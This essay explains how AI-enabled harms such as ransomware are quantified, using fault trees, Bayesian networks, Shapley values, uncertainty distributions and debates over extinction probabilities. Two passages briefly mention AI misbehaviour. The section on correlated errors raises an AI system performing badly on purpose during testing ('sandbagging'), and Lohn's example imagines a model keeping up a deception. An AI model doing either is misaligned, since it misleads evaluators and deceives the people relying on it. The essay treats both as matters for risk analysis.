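A benchmark is useful here only while the best models still fail some of its tasks, because after that its scores can't distinguish between strong models. It should also test something similar to the step being estimated, but this is often impossible. Neither of the two benchmarks tests how well an AI model deceives people, so estimates for the phishing steps have to be based on scores for other skills. The scores are even less directly related to the number of criminal groups.

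### Working back from the harm

The reactor study's two kinds of tree also work for attacks. A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works back to what must have happened first. Here the harm is that the firm pays a ransom. The attacker must have got in, spread and locked the files, and an AND gate joins these steps because the attack needs all of them. Getting in has its own branches, joined by an OR gate because the attacker could use either a stolen password or a flaw in the firm's software.

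If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ)

If stolen passwords work 37.5% of the time and software flaws work 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 50% chance of getting in (1 − 0.625 × 0.8).

The OR rule assumes that the attacker can try everything. Sometimes one attempt rules out another. Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who can send stolen data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but who would risk exposure by trying both. They use a third gate, CHOICE, for these cases. The chance of success is then an average of the methods' chances, weighted by how often attackers choose each one:

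P(success) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ, where qⱼ is the chance of choosing method j

An attacker who could try only one way in, and always picked the better one, would succeed 37.5% of the time instead of 50%.

The choice of gate changes the estimated effect of AI. Suppose AI raises the success rate of exploiting software flaws from 20% to 45%. Under the OR rule, the chance of getting in rises from 50% to about 66%. Under the CHOICE rule, it rises from 37.5% to 45%, because the attacker switches from stolen passwords to software flaws. If AI had raised the rate only to 35%, the attacker would have kept using stolen passwords, and the estimated uplift under the CHOICE rule would have been zero.

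The OR rule is also easy to apply in the wrong place. Both ways in lead to the same next step, spreading through the network, which has a 40% chance of success. The right calculation combines the ways in and then multiplies by 0.4, which gives 20%. Calculating each complete path first and then combining the two gives 21.8%, which is too high because it allows some attackers a second, independent try at spreading.

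### Following events forward

An event tree for the same example starts with an attack on a firm and branches at each step. Of the 500 attempts, 250 never get in, 150 get in but don't spread, 40 spread but collect no ransom, and 60 spread and collect one. A fault tree for the ransom payment would show only how those 60 payments came about.

Attacks that fail partway can still cause damage, which an event tree can include on its other branches. Murray and colleagues treat each step as a success or failure, and their formula assigns no damage to an attack that fails at any step. If each of the 190 partial break-ins costs $50,000 to clean up, they add $9.5 million a year to the $60 million.

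Each probability in the tree applies only to attackers who have reached that branch. In symbols, if s₁ to sₙ are the steps and s is success overall:

P(s) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given that". One mistake caused by leaving out this condition is double counting. An expert asked "how often do attackers spread through the network?" may think of all 500 attempts and answer 20%. The model then multiplies this by the 50% chance of getting in, which the expert had already allowed for.

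The other, less obvious mistake is to treat the attackers who pass one step as a random sample of all attackers. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, but 34% of attackers pass both. This is because most of those who pass the first step are skilled, so 68% of that group pass the second. An expert who correctly estimated both averages and multiplied them would get 25%, which is too low.

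Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded, which is easier than keeping the whole history in mind. This simplification makes no difference if an attacker can't reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. In a real attack, though, the attacker may move from machine to machine several times, and later moves are often easier because the same trick works again. The modellers ask experts for a single probability covering all these moves, and acknowledge that this is a lot to ask.

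A *bow-tie diagram* joins the two kinds of tree at the moment when control is lost, such as when an attacker takes over a firm's network. The fault tree on the left shows how that could happen, and the event tree on the right shows what could follow. Safeguards appear as barriers across the branches, such as password checks on the left and file backups on the right. The diagram makes it easy to notice when a firm has, say, five barriers against break-ins but none to limit the damage afterwards. Engineers often draw bow-ties without numbers. A bow-tie with numbers has the same strengths and weaknesses as the trees inside it.

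### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

The example of the skilled attackers is awkward to draw as a tree, because skill affects several branches. A *Bayesian network* can represent this directly. Each variable is a node, with arrows from the variables that directly influence it and a table or formula that gives its probabilities for every combination of their values. Skill becomes a node with arrows to both steps. A modeller can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its causes. If an attacker has got in, the probability that this attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 80%.

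Neil, Fenton and Tailor (2005), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Model Expected and Unexpected Operational Losses*, use illustrative figures for a bank to show how much a shared cause can matter. In one version of their model, the number of losses in a year is independent of their size. In the other, both depend on how well the bank controls its operations, so weak controls bring more losses and larger ones in the same year. The average number and size of losses are almost the same in both versions, but the loss that the bank exceeds in only one year out of a hundred rises from about $1.9 million in the first to about $4.9 million in the second.

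Murray and colleagues chose Bayesian networks for these reasons and put small trees inside them. They had considered a fault tree of the attacker's options in one typical company network, but rejected it because no single network represents all the others, data at that level of detail is scarce, and experts could not supply so many estimates. For simplicity, they also left many possible arrows out of their Bayesian networks, so the number of attackers, for example, doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed.

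The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, which makes feedback hard to represent. If successful attacks lead to better defences, which then reduce successful attacks, the modeller needs a separate copy of the network for each period. Murray and colleagues use a single copy that covers one year.

### The same attack with AI

Now suppose that the criminals in the example get help from AI, and experts estimate that every factor rises a little.

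| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.20 | 18% |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 | 1.20 | 18% |
| Chance of success | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.75 | 55% |
| – getting in | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 18% |
| – spreading, once in | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 22% |
| – locking files and collecting a ransom | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 | 15% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.10 | 9% |
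| **Annual damage** | **$60 million** | **$166 million** | **2.77** | **100%** |

The damage nearly triples, even though no factor rises by more than a quarter unless the three steps are counted as one. This is one of the more useful things a risk model can show, because someone who tested AI on each step separately might find every result reassuring.

The last column shows how much of the rise is due to each factor. A factor's contribution in dollars depends on the order in which the factors change. The 20 extra groups add $12 million if they are added before the other factors change, and nearly $28 million if they are added last. *Shapley values*, from game theory, solve this problem by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order.

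Murray and colleagues apply Shapley values to the logarithm of the damage. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a factor makes the same contribution in any order. When every factor rises, the formula is short:

share of the rise = ln(factor's ratio) / ln(total ratio)

For the number of groups, this is ln 1.20 / ln 2.77, or 0.18 / 1.02, which is about 18%. If a factor falls, its logarithm is negative, and the modellers divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the logarithms. Averaging the dollar amounts over all 24 possible orders would have given much the same shares in this example: 18%, 18%, 54% and 10%.

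The chance of success has the largest share in the table partly because it contains three steps, none of which accounts for more than 22% on its own. The shares measure how much each factor contributed to the rise in damage, so they don't show where a defence would do most good. Halving any factor would halve the $166 million. This is true even of the damage per success, which contributed only 9% of the rise and which a firm might halve quite cheaply by keeping good backups.

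### What the structure leaves out

The fault tree had two ways into the network, and a real attacker might find another. Modellers can allow for this with a *leak term*, an extra probability that the attacker gets in by some route the model doesn't name. It works like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but inside a single step. If the leak is ℓ, the OR rule becomes:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) ∏(1 − pⱼ)

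A leak of 10% raises the chance of getting in from 50% to 55%, and the annual damage without AI from $60 million to $66 million. Murray and colleagues accept that a leak term belongs in their models but set it to zero for simplicity.

Zero is a reasonable starting point for the leak term when the chance of getting in is estimated from records of all break-ins, because those records include routes that nobody has named. Zero is much harder to defend for the uplift from AI. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can create failure paths that are missing from the tree. If AI raises the leak from 10% to 30% by finding unfamiliar ways in, a model with no leak term leaves out that increase.

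The estimate will be too low if the model omits a route an attacker could take or includes steps an attacker could skip, and too high if it omits an obstacle. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also give an absurdly small result, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

The table also leaves out how people respond when the results of attacks change. The average attempt does $120,000 of damage without AI and $231,000 with it. If criminals' income rises in proportion, they earn almost twice as much per attempt, and an increase from 100 groups to 120 looks rather small. Having 200 groups would raise the damage with AI to $277 million. But firms that lose this much money will spend more on defence. If they push the chance of spreading back down to 0.4, the damage with 120 groups would fall to $133 million.

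Murray and colleagues hold defences constant, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Holding them constant may be fair for the first few months after a new AI model comes out, but it would be strange over several years, because attackers would run out of easy targets and governments would probably step in. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and lock its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them, so a risk model with a step for locking files describes less and less of what the group does.

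### How finely to divide

Adding more steps would let the modeller include more of these effects. Murray and colleagues argue that smaller steps lead to narrower questions, which are easier to answer, match the narrow skills that benchmarks test, and show which step is holding attackers back.

Murray and colleagues also describe the problems with dividing a model into narrower steps. An expert who knows how often a certain kind of attacker gets into networks may not know how often each technique works, and the modeller's list of techniques will be incomplete. Experts who answer narrow questions may also picture different attacks. One might imagine a quick raid that is likely to get in but unlikely to spread, while another imagines a patient attack that is unlikely to get in but likely to spread. Combining the first expert's chance of getting in with the second's chance of spreading gives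 a result that fits neither attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it, or when there is data on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they would rather cover many hazards roughly than a few in detail.

### Asking for the total instead

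A modeller could also skip the steps, show cybersecurity experts a new AI model and everything known about what it can do, and ask them how much damage it will cause in a year.

The main argument for this is that experts can take account of whatever they think matters. They know that profitable attacks attract more criminals and that victims improve their defences. They may also expect defenders to use the same AI to find and fix flaws, or governments to intervene if losses become very large. A fixed formula includes only what its designer put in, and leaving out one such influence can change the answer more than all the careful work on individual steps. Experts can also learn far more from a detailed description of an AI model than from its score on two benchmarks.

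Agreement on the steps can also be misleading. If experts agree on every factor in the table but disagree tenfold about the total, some of them must reject the way the modeller combined the factors. A modeller who asked only about the factors would publish a narrow range that hid this disagreement. On this view, modellers should treat estimates of single steps as evidence for a broader judgement rather than multiply them mechanically. The comparison with nuclear power is weak here too, because nobody has a reliable description of how the criminal economy fits together.

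Defenders of the step-by-step method reply that a direct question leaves each expert to work through the steps in their head, where nobody can inspect them. Two experts who give different totals may disagree about AI or may have different attacks in mind, and narrower questions help to separate these cases. A single total also can't show which step deserves a new safeguard. When criminals and victims react to each other, experts may be no better than a formula at working out the result in their heads. Neil and colleagues make a similar point about banks, claiming that experts find it hard to combine the frequency and size of losses mentally and much easier to estimate them separately.

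Easier questions don't necessarily lead to a better total estimate, which weakens this reply. The modeller may combine the steps badly and lose the accuracy that experts gain on each one.

### Evidence from experiments

Psychologists and forecasters have tested whether splitting up a question improves the answer. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. Answering in parts worked better, especially for questions about which people knew little.

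In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later predicted that splitting a quantity into factors to multiply would help only when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, they found that splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but not on six others. In their own experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain values.

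The annual damage from AI-assisted crime is large and uncertain, so these findings support splitting it into factors, but they don't show whether the modeller has chosen the right ones. People seem to gain less when they have to work out the breakdown themselves. In the experiment in *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment*, people judged whether a wrong answer to a factual question was too high or too low. Their accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% after a tutorial on breaking such questions into parts.

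Splitting an estimate into parts may also do little to reduce overconfidence. In the experiments reported in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students estimated how long their own projects would take. They gave a 1% chance to regions at the edges of their ranges, but almost half of the actual times fell there. Having the students think of generous upper and lower limits reduced this overconfidence, while having them estimate each subtask separately didn't.

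Multiplication is also especially sensitive to errors in the same direction, according to *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method. An expert who is too impressed by AI can inflate the total by overrating each factor a little, just as a developer can shrink it by slightly lowering every factor. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out.

No specialist in these experiments had to forecast attacks with a tool that criminals had barely begun to use. The experiments support separating frequency, success and harm better than they support a chain of fourteen tactics, which gives experts more chances to repeat the same mistake. In a fairer test for AI risk, experts would estimate the total directly as well as estimating each step. If the steps multiply to $166 million but the direct estimates centre on $800 million, the modeller can ask the experts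 what they considered that the steps leave out.

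## How uncertainty is represented

The ransomware example gave every factor a single value, although nobody could know the number of criminal groups or their success rate that exactly. A full model needs a probability for each value a factor might have. Some of these probabilities can come from records in the case of ransomware, but it is less obvious what a probability describes when a catastrophe has never happened.

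### Frequencies and beliefs

"Probability" has two common meanings, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) explain in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of attempts to estimate the risk of human extinction. Frequentists mean how often something happens over many repetitions. Bayesians mean how strongly a person believes that it will happen, and they revise that belief by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, when new evidence arrives. If 60 out of 500 recorded attacks succeeded, the 12% success rate is a frequency, but the chance that AI will destroy humanity this century can only be a degree of belief. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends this second use, with examples that also include a single election and a landing on Mars.

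Bets can test whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone who thinks an event is 20% likely should pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. Someone who gives a 30% chance to a major cyber disaster next year, and an 80% chance to no disaster, would pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each outcome. Only one of the tickets will pay $1, so this person is certain to lose 10 cents, and at least one of the two beliefs has to change.

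Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, and scoring rules test for that. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An expert who says 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. If she believes 20%, she expects an average score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.18 by saying 5%, so her expected score is best when she reports what she believes. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to whatever happened. It penalises overconfidence much more heavily, and an expert who says 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

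Neither test works directly on extinction, because nobody would be left to settle the bet or calculate the scores. Evidence can still change people's beliefs, but it may have to be very strong. Bayes' theorem needs a starting belief, or *prior*, and Beard and colleagues note that priors matter far more than usual when evidence is sparse. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability that a danger is real and another starts with 10%. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Their probabilities rise to 0.2% and 18%. After ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength, they would reach 51% and 99%.

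In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that might help such people agree sooner. People worried about AI and sceptics each spent 25 to 100 hours on the subject. Their forecasts typically differed by 22.7 percentage points. Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, one of the most useful they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

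### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on probabilities of existential risk from AI, though they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation, and that a probability does not provide one unless the forecaster can justify it. They consider three possible justifications.

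An inductive estimate is based on similar past events. Insurers, for example, have records of millions of drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change an estimate by 20%, a difference they can accept. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

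A deductive estimate is based on a theory of how the event would come about. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often an impact large enough to ruin agriculture would occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

Only a forecaster's personal judgement remains. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. After the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the highest quarter of the experts' estimates were at least 100 times the lowest quarter of the superforecasters'.

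Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record may not show whether to trust their estimates of rare events, because scoring rules barely penalise overestimates. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second.

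Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, spread evenly over all probabilities, so luck on ordinary questions hides the difference on rare ones. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A simpler check is to count how many of the predicted events happen. If someone correctly gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. Scoring can therefore expose a habit of overrating rare events, but the critique holds on one point, because scoring can't show that skill at predicting rare bank failures carries over to AI.

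Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters who are unsure between a low and a high figure report the high one to avoid the logarithmic score's penalty. They concede in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. The mean is also the right figure for a single event, so an expert who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%, and isn't exaggerating by doing so.

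Other replies concern the essay's policy conclusion that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that this claim also requires confidence about the risk, and that a policy should be sound whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a political principle, and people who would place the burden on AI developers can reject it without disputing anything about probability.

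Another reader strengthened the critique by comparing AI with asteroids. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on us, so astronomers can estimate the risk if nobody acts. An AI developer that makes its product reliable is already reducing the risk, so it is unclear what "if nobody acts" would mean for AI. Beard and colleagues address this by assuming that people keep reducing risk about as much as they do now, which works only if all forecasters picture the same amount of effort.

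### How far the critique reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to extinction and public policy. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, because these come often enough for forecasters to build a track record. Their argument does not apply to most of the ransomware model for the same reason. Lohn (2026) writes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics.

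Engineered epidemics fall in between. Deliberate attacks are very rare, but Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of recent ones at least puts an upper limit on the baseline risk, and researchers can measure some steps in a laboratory. For loss of control, the critique applies almost in full. A modeller could extend the trend in deaths caused by AI so far, but the resulting estimate would be very low because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, it would describe today's technology and not the systems people fear.

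A single risk model can combine estimates that have data behind them, such as how often criminals get into small firms' networks, with estimates that have very little, such as how many new criminals a much better AI model would attract next year.

### Chance and ignorance

Lohn illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a six-sided die that has three faces hidden. Of the visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. Uncertainty about which face will come up is *aleatory*, meaning it is due to chance, and studying the die can't reduce it. Uncertainty about what is on the hidden faces is *epistemic*, and anyone could remove it by turning the die over.

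Lohn thinks the uncertainty about the risk of an AI catastrophe is mainly epistemic. An experiment might show that a model keeps up a deception 85% of the time. That would be useful information about the randomness in the model's behaviour, but researchers would still not know when a model would begin to deceive people in earnest, or how society would respond.

The same factor can contain both kinds of uncertainty. Criminal groups differ in how many attacks they carry out, and this variation would remain even if the police had a complete list. Uncertainty about the average number of attacks per group would shrink as the list got longer.

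Modellers can also be unsure whether their model has the right structure. In the ransomware example, the damage ranged from $133 million to $277 million depending on how criminals and firms react. Putting ranges on the original factors would not reveal this spread, because it comes from how the factors combine.

Uncertainty about a model's structure matters most when the estimated risk is tiny. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about eleven in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. A modeller can run several structures and compare the results, but the 1% has to come from judgement, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong.

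### From a best guess to a distribution

Experts usually give a best guess and a range, using the procedures described in the next section. The modeller turns these into a *probability distribution*, a curve that shows how likely each value is.

For a probability, the usual choice is the *Beta distribution*, which stays between 0 and 1. Its height at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

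The ratio of α to β sets where the curve is centred, and larger values of both make it narrower. Murray and colleagues, for instance, estimate the chance that a ransomware group manages to run its own code on a small firm's computers. Their best guess is 50%, with a 90% range from 20% to 90%. They say their sources for this step are weak.

A Beta curve with α = 2.5 and β = 1.9 fits the expert's range of 20% to 90% well, with about 5% of the probability below the range and about 5% above it. But this curve peaks at about 62%, rather than at the expert's most likely value of 50%. Any Beta curve that peaks at 50% is symmetric, so it can't fit a range that extends further above 50% than below it. Because a Beta curve has only two parameters, it can't in general match the peak and both ends of the range, and the modeller has to decide which of the three to match less closely.

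For quantities, such as attempts per year, Murray and colleagues use the *PERT distribution*, a stretched Beta curve with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A PERT distribution with a minimum of 2 attempts, a most likely value of 5 and a maximum of 20 has a mean of 7. An expert's 90% range doesn't give the minimum and maximum, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the range. The maximum prevents absurd results, but it also assigns zero probability to anything above it, which is a strong claim about criminals with a new tool.

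The *lognormal distribution* has no maximum. The logarithm of the quantity follows the ordinary bell curve, which suits an expert who thinks in multiples, such as "about 10, give or take a factor of ten". If this is a 90% range, from 1 to 100, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40

and the mean is e^(σ²/2), or 2.7, times the median. The high values pull the mean up to 27, although half of the probability lies below 10. Murray and colleagues mention lognormal curves for costs as a possible extension, but keep to the Beta family for simplicity.

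### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying a factor that has a Beta distribution by one that has a PERT distribution usually gives a distribution with no simple formula. A *Monte Carlo simulation* avoids the problem by drawing one value at random from each factor's distribution, calculating the damage, and recording the result. After 10,000 repetitions, the modeller sorts the results. The 500th from the bottom and the 500th from the top mark a 90% range, and the middle result is the median.

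Murray and colleagues run a single loop of this kind, in which each draw is one guess at the true averages. The spread of the results therefore reflects how unsure the experts are about average annual damage, but not random variation from year to year. Their simulation can support the claim that average annual damage has a 90% chance of exceeding $1 billion, but not the same claim about next year's damage. The abstract of their paper doesn't clearly distinguish the two claims.

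Luck makes little difference to annual damage when attacks are frequent and small. If 500 attempts each have a 12% chance of success and each success costs $1 million, luck alone keeps annual damage between about $48 million and $72 million in nine years out of ten. For rare, large attacks, annual damage depends almost entirely on luck. An attack that has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 billion appears in a single loop as its average, $100 million a year, even though 98% of years would have no damage and the rest would have $5 billion.

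A *two-level simulation* separates the two kinds of uncertainty. An outer loop draws the averages, and an inner loop simulates many possible years for each set of averages. This takes more computing, but the main drawback is that experts must also estimate how much attacks vary in size. Murray and colleagues left out the inner loop to keep the models simple. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling such extremes separately.

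### Three uncertain factors

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year and the average attempt does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. Each of the three figures is the median of a lognormal distribution whose 90% range runs from one tenth of the median to 10 times the median.

If the factors are independent, a low value of one will often offset a high value of another. The variances of the logarithms add, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √3 and the total is uncertain by a factor of 10^√3, or 54, in either direction. If the factors are fully correlated, all three are too high or too low together, and the total is uncertain by a factor of 10³, or 1,000. The middle row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms.

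| Relation between factors | Median | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | $185,000 to $540 million | $190 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $10 million | $36,000 to $2.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Fully correlated | $10 million | $10,000 to $10 billion | $68 billion |

The mean is about 19 times the median in the top row and more than 6,700 times the median in the bottom row. Multiplying three best guesses would give $10 million in every case and would not show these gaps between the mean and the median.

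In the lower two rows, the mean is above the top of the 90% range because a few enormous values pull it up. Even with independent factors, the top 5% of outcomes account for 78% of the mean. With full correlation, half of the mean comes from outcomes rarer than 1 in 75,000, so a simulation with 10,000 draws would usually contain none of them and give a mean that is far too low.

These are also the outcomes that nobody has evidence about, and the experts who gave 90% ranges weren't asked about an upper limit on damage. If the modeller caps damage at $1 trillion a year, the mean in the bottom row falls from $68 billion to about $8 billion, while the median and the 90% range stay the same.

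Some people conclude that modellers should not report means. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Bates wrote for a prize competition, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

A statement that the risk is probably low can be true and still mislead. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, the risk is probably 1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean, 12.6%. The mean is the relevant figure for someone who has to decide now, without knowing which risk is the true one. The median, here 1%, is still worth reporting next to it because it hardly depends on guesses about extremes. If the two are far apart, readers should ask what the modeller assumed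 about the worst cases.

### Fat tails

The *tail* of a distribution covers its extreme values. In a fat tail, the probability of an event falls slowly as its size increases. Beard and colleagues report that some researchers have assumed a fat-tailed *power law* for deaths from biological attacks, while another assumed a thin-tailed exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics.

The choice of probability distribution can matter more than any number in the model. Suppose that 1% of some kind of attack kills more than 100 people. Under one simple power law, an attack ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, so 0.01% of attacks kill more than 10,000. Under an exponential distribution that fits the same 1%, the chance is about 1 in 10^200, which is effectively zero. A record of a few dozen small attacks could be consistent with either distribution.

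With this power law, attacks that kill between 100 and 1,000 people contribute as much to the average as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on for each tenfold increase. The average therefore grows without limit unless the modeller sets a maximum, such as the world's population. Reporting how often deaths would exceed 1,000, 10,000 or a million is then more useful than any average.

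### When factors are wrong together

Modellers often assume independence because it makes the calculation easy, and the table shows how much this assumption can hide. In AI risk models, errors in different estimates can share a cause, which is the test of the AI itself. The testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the system's abilities, or the system may have performed badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other factor if they modelled it.

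Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests underrate an AI system, and that if they do, each of three steps in an attack is twice as likely to succeed as modelled. Expected damage therefore has a 10% chance of being eight times as high as modelled, which raises its average by 70%. If the three errors were treated as independent, each with a 10% chance, the chance of an eightfold increase would be only 0.1%, and the average would rise by 33%.

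The most direct solution is to add the common cause, such as the attackers' skill in the earlier example, to the Bayesian network. The modeller must then name the cause and estimate its effects. Murray and colleagues prefer this approach in principle but left most such links out of their cyber models. They do draw all the factors in each run from the same expert's estimates, so that an expert who is pessimistic about one step can be pessimistic about the rest.

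When the modeller expects factors to move together but can't say why, a *copula* can link them without changing their individual distributions. A copula describes how the factors' percentiles are related. To use the simplest one, the modeller draws a set of correlated numbers from the bell curve, one for each factor, and converts each to a percentile. If a factor's number falls at the 90th percentile, the modeller uses the 90th percentile of that factor's own distribution.

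A copula makes an implicit assumption about how often two factors are extreme at the same time. With a correlation of 0.5, the simplest copula gives only a 13% chance that the second factor is in its top 1% when the first one is. Other copulas with a similar overall correlation make joint extremes much more common. Estimates of the worst outcomes depend on which copula is used, but data from ordinary years can't show which one is right.

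### Bands, intervals and beliefs

All these methods produce a single precise distribution, which may imply more knowledge than anyone has. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessors of new and catastrophic risks should choose from probability bands that span orders of magnitude. A range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" is easier to defend than 0.4%, and unlike "low", it means the same to every reader.

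Bands are imprecise, however. A risk could rise from 0.11% to 0.9% without leaving its band, while a tiny change near the edge could move it into the next one. The range of uncertainty also widens quickly when bands are multiplied. If a dangerous capability, its misuse and the resulting harm each have a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

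*Probability intervals* have limits that the assessor chooses. The lower limit is the most the assessor would pay for the $1 ticket, and the upper limit is the least they would sell one for. Somebody who knows very little might buy only below 1 cent and sell only above 30 cents. Intervals that reflect what the assessor actually knows can become too wide to use. For example, if two events each have a 50% chance and the assessor knows nothing about how they are related, the chance that both happen could be anywhere between 0% and 50%.

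Lohn recommends a related method that measures the evidence for and against an event separately. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for the event, and *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die with three hidden faces, one of the six faces is known to have a star, so Belief in a star is 1/6. Two faces are known not to have one, so Plausibility is 4/6. An estimate based only on the visible faces would give a probability of 1/3.

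An expert's view then has three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn shows that a probability of 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0 from an expert who claims to know everything relevant, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 from one who knows almost nothing. Plausibility is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A policymaker would probably want to commission research in the second case, but couldn't identify that case from the 25% alone.

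Using Belief and Plausibility has considerable drawbacks. Lohn admits that experts have less practice with them than with probabilities, and that the rules for combining them can give paradoxical results. If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one popular rule gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 4% and another gives 32%. There is no agreed way to turn Belief and Plausibility into a decision. Lohn's complaint that probability mixes up chance and ignorance applies to a single number but not to a two-level simulation, which separates them.

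### Choosing under several models

Methods for *deep uncertainty*, where people can't agree on the model or its probabilities, start from the available options. An analyst works out how each option would perform under many models and looks for one that does tolerably well in all of them.

In this made-up example, three models give very different estimates of annual damage. Monitoring costs $40 million a year and halves the damage. Restricting the AI system's release costs $1 billion and prevents 90% of the damage. The table shows the total cost of each option, including the remaining damage.

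| Damage without a safeguard | No safeguard | Monitoring | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $65 million | $1,005 million |
| $500 million | $500 million | $290 million | $1,050 million |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion |

A common rule, *minimax regret*, compares each option with the best option in the same row and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Restricted release is never more than $955 million worse than the best option, while monitoring could be $7 billion worse, so the rule favours restricted release. Without the bottom row, it would favour monitoring by a wide margin.

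Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which rules out restriction here. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends research to reduce uncertainty and a general ability to withstand disasters. Their critic in the comments would insist on keeping the bottom row. The method can't settle this dispute, because excluding a model for being far-fetched amounts to giving it a probability close to zero.

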